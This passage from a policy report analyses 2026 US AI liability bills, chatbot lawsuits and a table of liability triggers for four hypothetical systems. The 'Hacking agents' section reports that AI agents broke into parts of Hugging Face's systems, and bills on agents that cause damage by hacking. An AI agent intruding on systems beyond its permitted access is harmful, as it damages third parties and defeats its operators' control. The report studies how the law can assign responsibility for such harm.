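- a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Only the first two depend on carelessness. The last applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that an unexpected ability was not part of the product's design.

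A claimant who alleges careless design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This could be expensive, because her experts might have to retrain a model. She doesn't have to show this if the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill doesn't clearly apply the requirement to strict liability claims, so claimants would have good reason to bring those, and developers would have good reason to argue that the requirement applies to them too. A court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

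Breaking an applicable product safety law would make the system defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. A.I. developers would presumably argue that the state frontier laws regulate companies and are not product safety laws.

The bill's treatment of deployers is less satisfactory. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent. If a hospital carefully uses system B, which kills 120 patients, and the startup goes bankrupt, the hospital could owe the whole $1.2 billion, with a worthless right to recover it from the startup. The bill also defines people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers, so an individual customer could in theory face the same liability. The rule gives hospitals a strong reason to buy from developers with money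 or insurance, but a cap on what a blameless deployer owes would make it fairer.

The Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* says this could raise constitutional concerns. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, has very similar rules. The draft combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims with a separate duty of care for chatbots, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

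### Hacking agents and injured third parties

In autumn 2026 several members of Congress turned their attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hawley told a Senate hearing that when someone makes a product recklessly and it causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

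On 1 October he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal anti-hacking statute. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

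The bill's test for developers combines capability with conduct, and it does not reward bad testing. A developer that never tested its model for hacking may still have had reason to know the model could do it. The startup behind system B, for example, could hardly claim surprise if it had trained B on the outputs of a model famous for its hacking. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help victims of a toxin or a wrong dose, and courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

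Dickinson Wright also notes that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would make such terms unenforceable where they unreasonably limit liability under the Act or state law. Even without the Act, the terms wouldn't bind the injured cyclist, but she needs a claim of her own.

Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft she released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when the developers' agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

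### What Congress has done

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte on a reworked bill, which would add audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

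Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when the new members take office in January. Liability may still have better prospects than regulation. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, but by mid-October his administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

### Chatbot injuries in court

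People have sued over harms from AI without waiting for Congress to legislate. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the service, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed.

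The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. She also let the claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

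OpenAI won a defamation case in a Georgia court in the same month as the *Garcia* ruling. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled against him for several reasons, including that he had not shown negligence. OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and the court declined to treat releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes as negligent in itself.

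Neither ruling depended on the size of the model or the compute used to train it. Judge Conway could not have learned from the training compute whether the app checked ages. A size test could have done harm in her case, since it might have covered Google but not the startup that ran the app. The use of the product did matter, because a company whose product invites teenagers into intimate conversations has to foresee different dangers from one whose product summarises contracts.

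The courts reached these results under ordinary law, but the AI LEAD Act would help later claimants by establishing that chatbots are products. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing that included testimony from parents of teenagers who had died.

### Every trigger applied to the four systems

The table shows whether each trigger would apply to the maker of each system if the system harmed one person or 120. "Both" means it would apply in either case. The table assumes that the harm is of a kind the rule covers, and that the maker sells its system commercially, was careless but not reckless, and published whatever the rule requires. In the row on use, the operator is liable instead of the maker.

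| Trigger | Legal effect | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 (state safety laws) | Safety duties | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Compute above 10^26 (ARCH Act) | Strict liability | 120 only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Compute above 10^26 (SB 3444) | Bars the claim | 120 only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| More than two trillion training tokens (Future of Life Institute, 2024) | Strict liability | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |
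| Mainly biological training data, at any compute (hypothetical) | Presumption that the data contributed | Neither | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Behaviour learned from data (Rhode Island, 2026) | Liability for conduct that would be wrongful in a human | Both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Opacity that makes proof excessively difficult (EU Product Liability Directive) | Presumed defect or causation | Probably both | Probably both | Probably both | Only if its code is very tangled |
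| Autonomy (Bathaee's sliding scale) | Liability for careless supervision | If unsupervised | If unsupervised | If unsupervised | If unsupervised |
| Dangerous capability (hypothetical) | Strict liability | If tests find it | If tests find it | If tests find it | Unlikely |
| High-risk use (European Parliament, 2020) | Strict liability, up to €2 million in total | If the annex lists it | If the annex lists it | If the annex lists it | If the annex lists it |
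| Developer size plus compute (FRONTIER Act) | Safety plan and audits | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Careless conduct (negligence or the AI LEAD Act) | Compensation | Both | Both | Both | Both |
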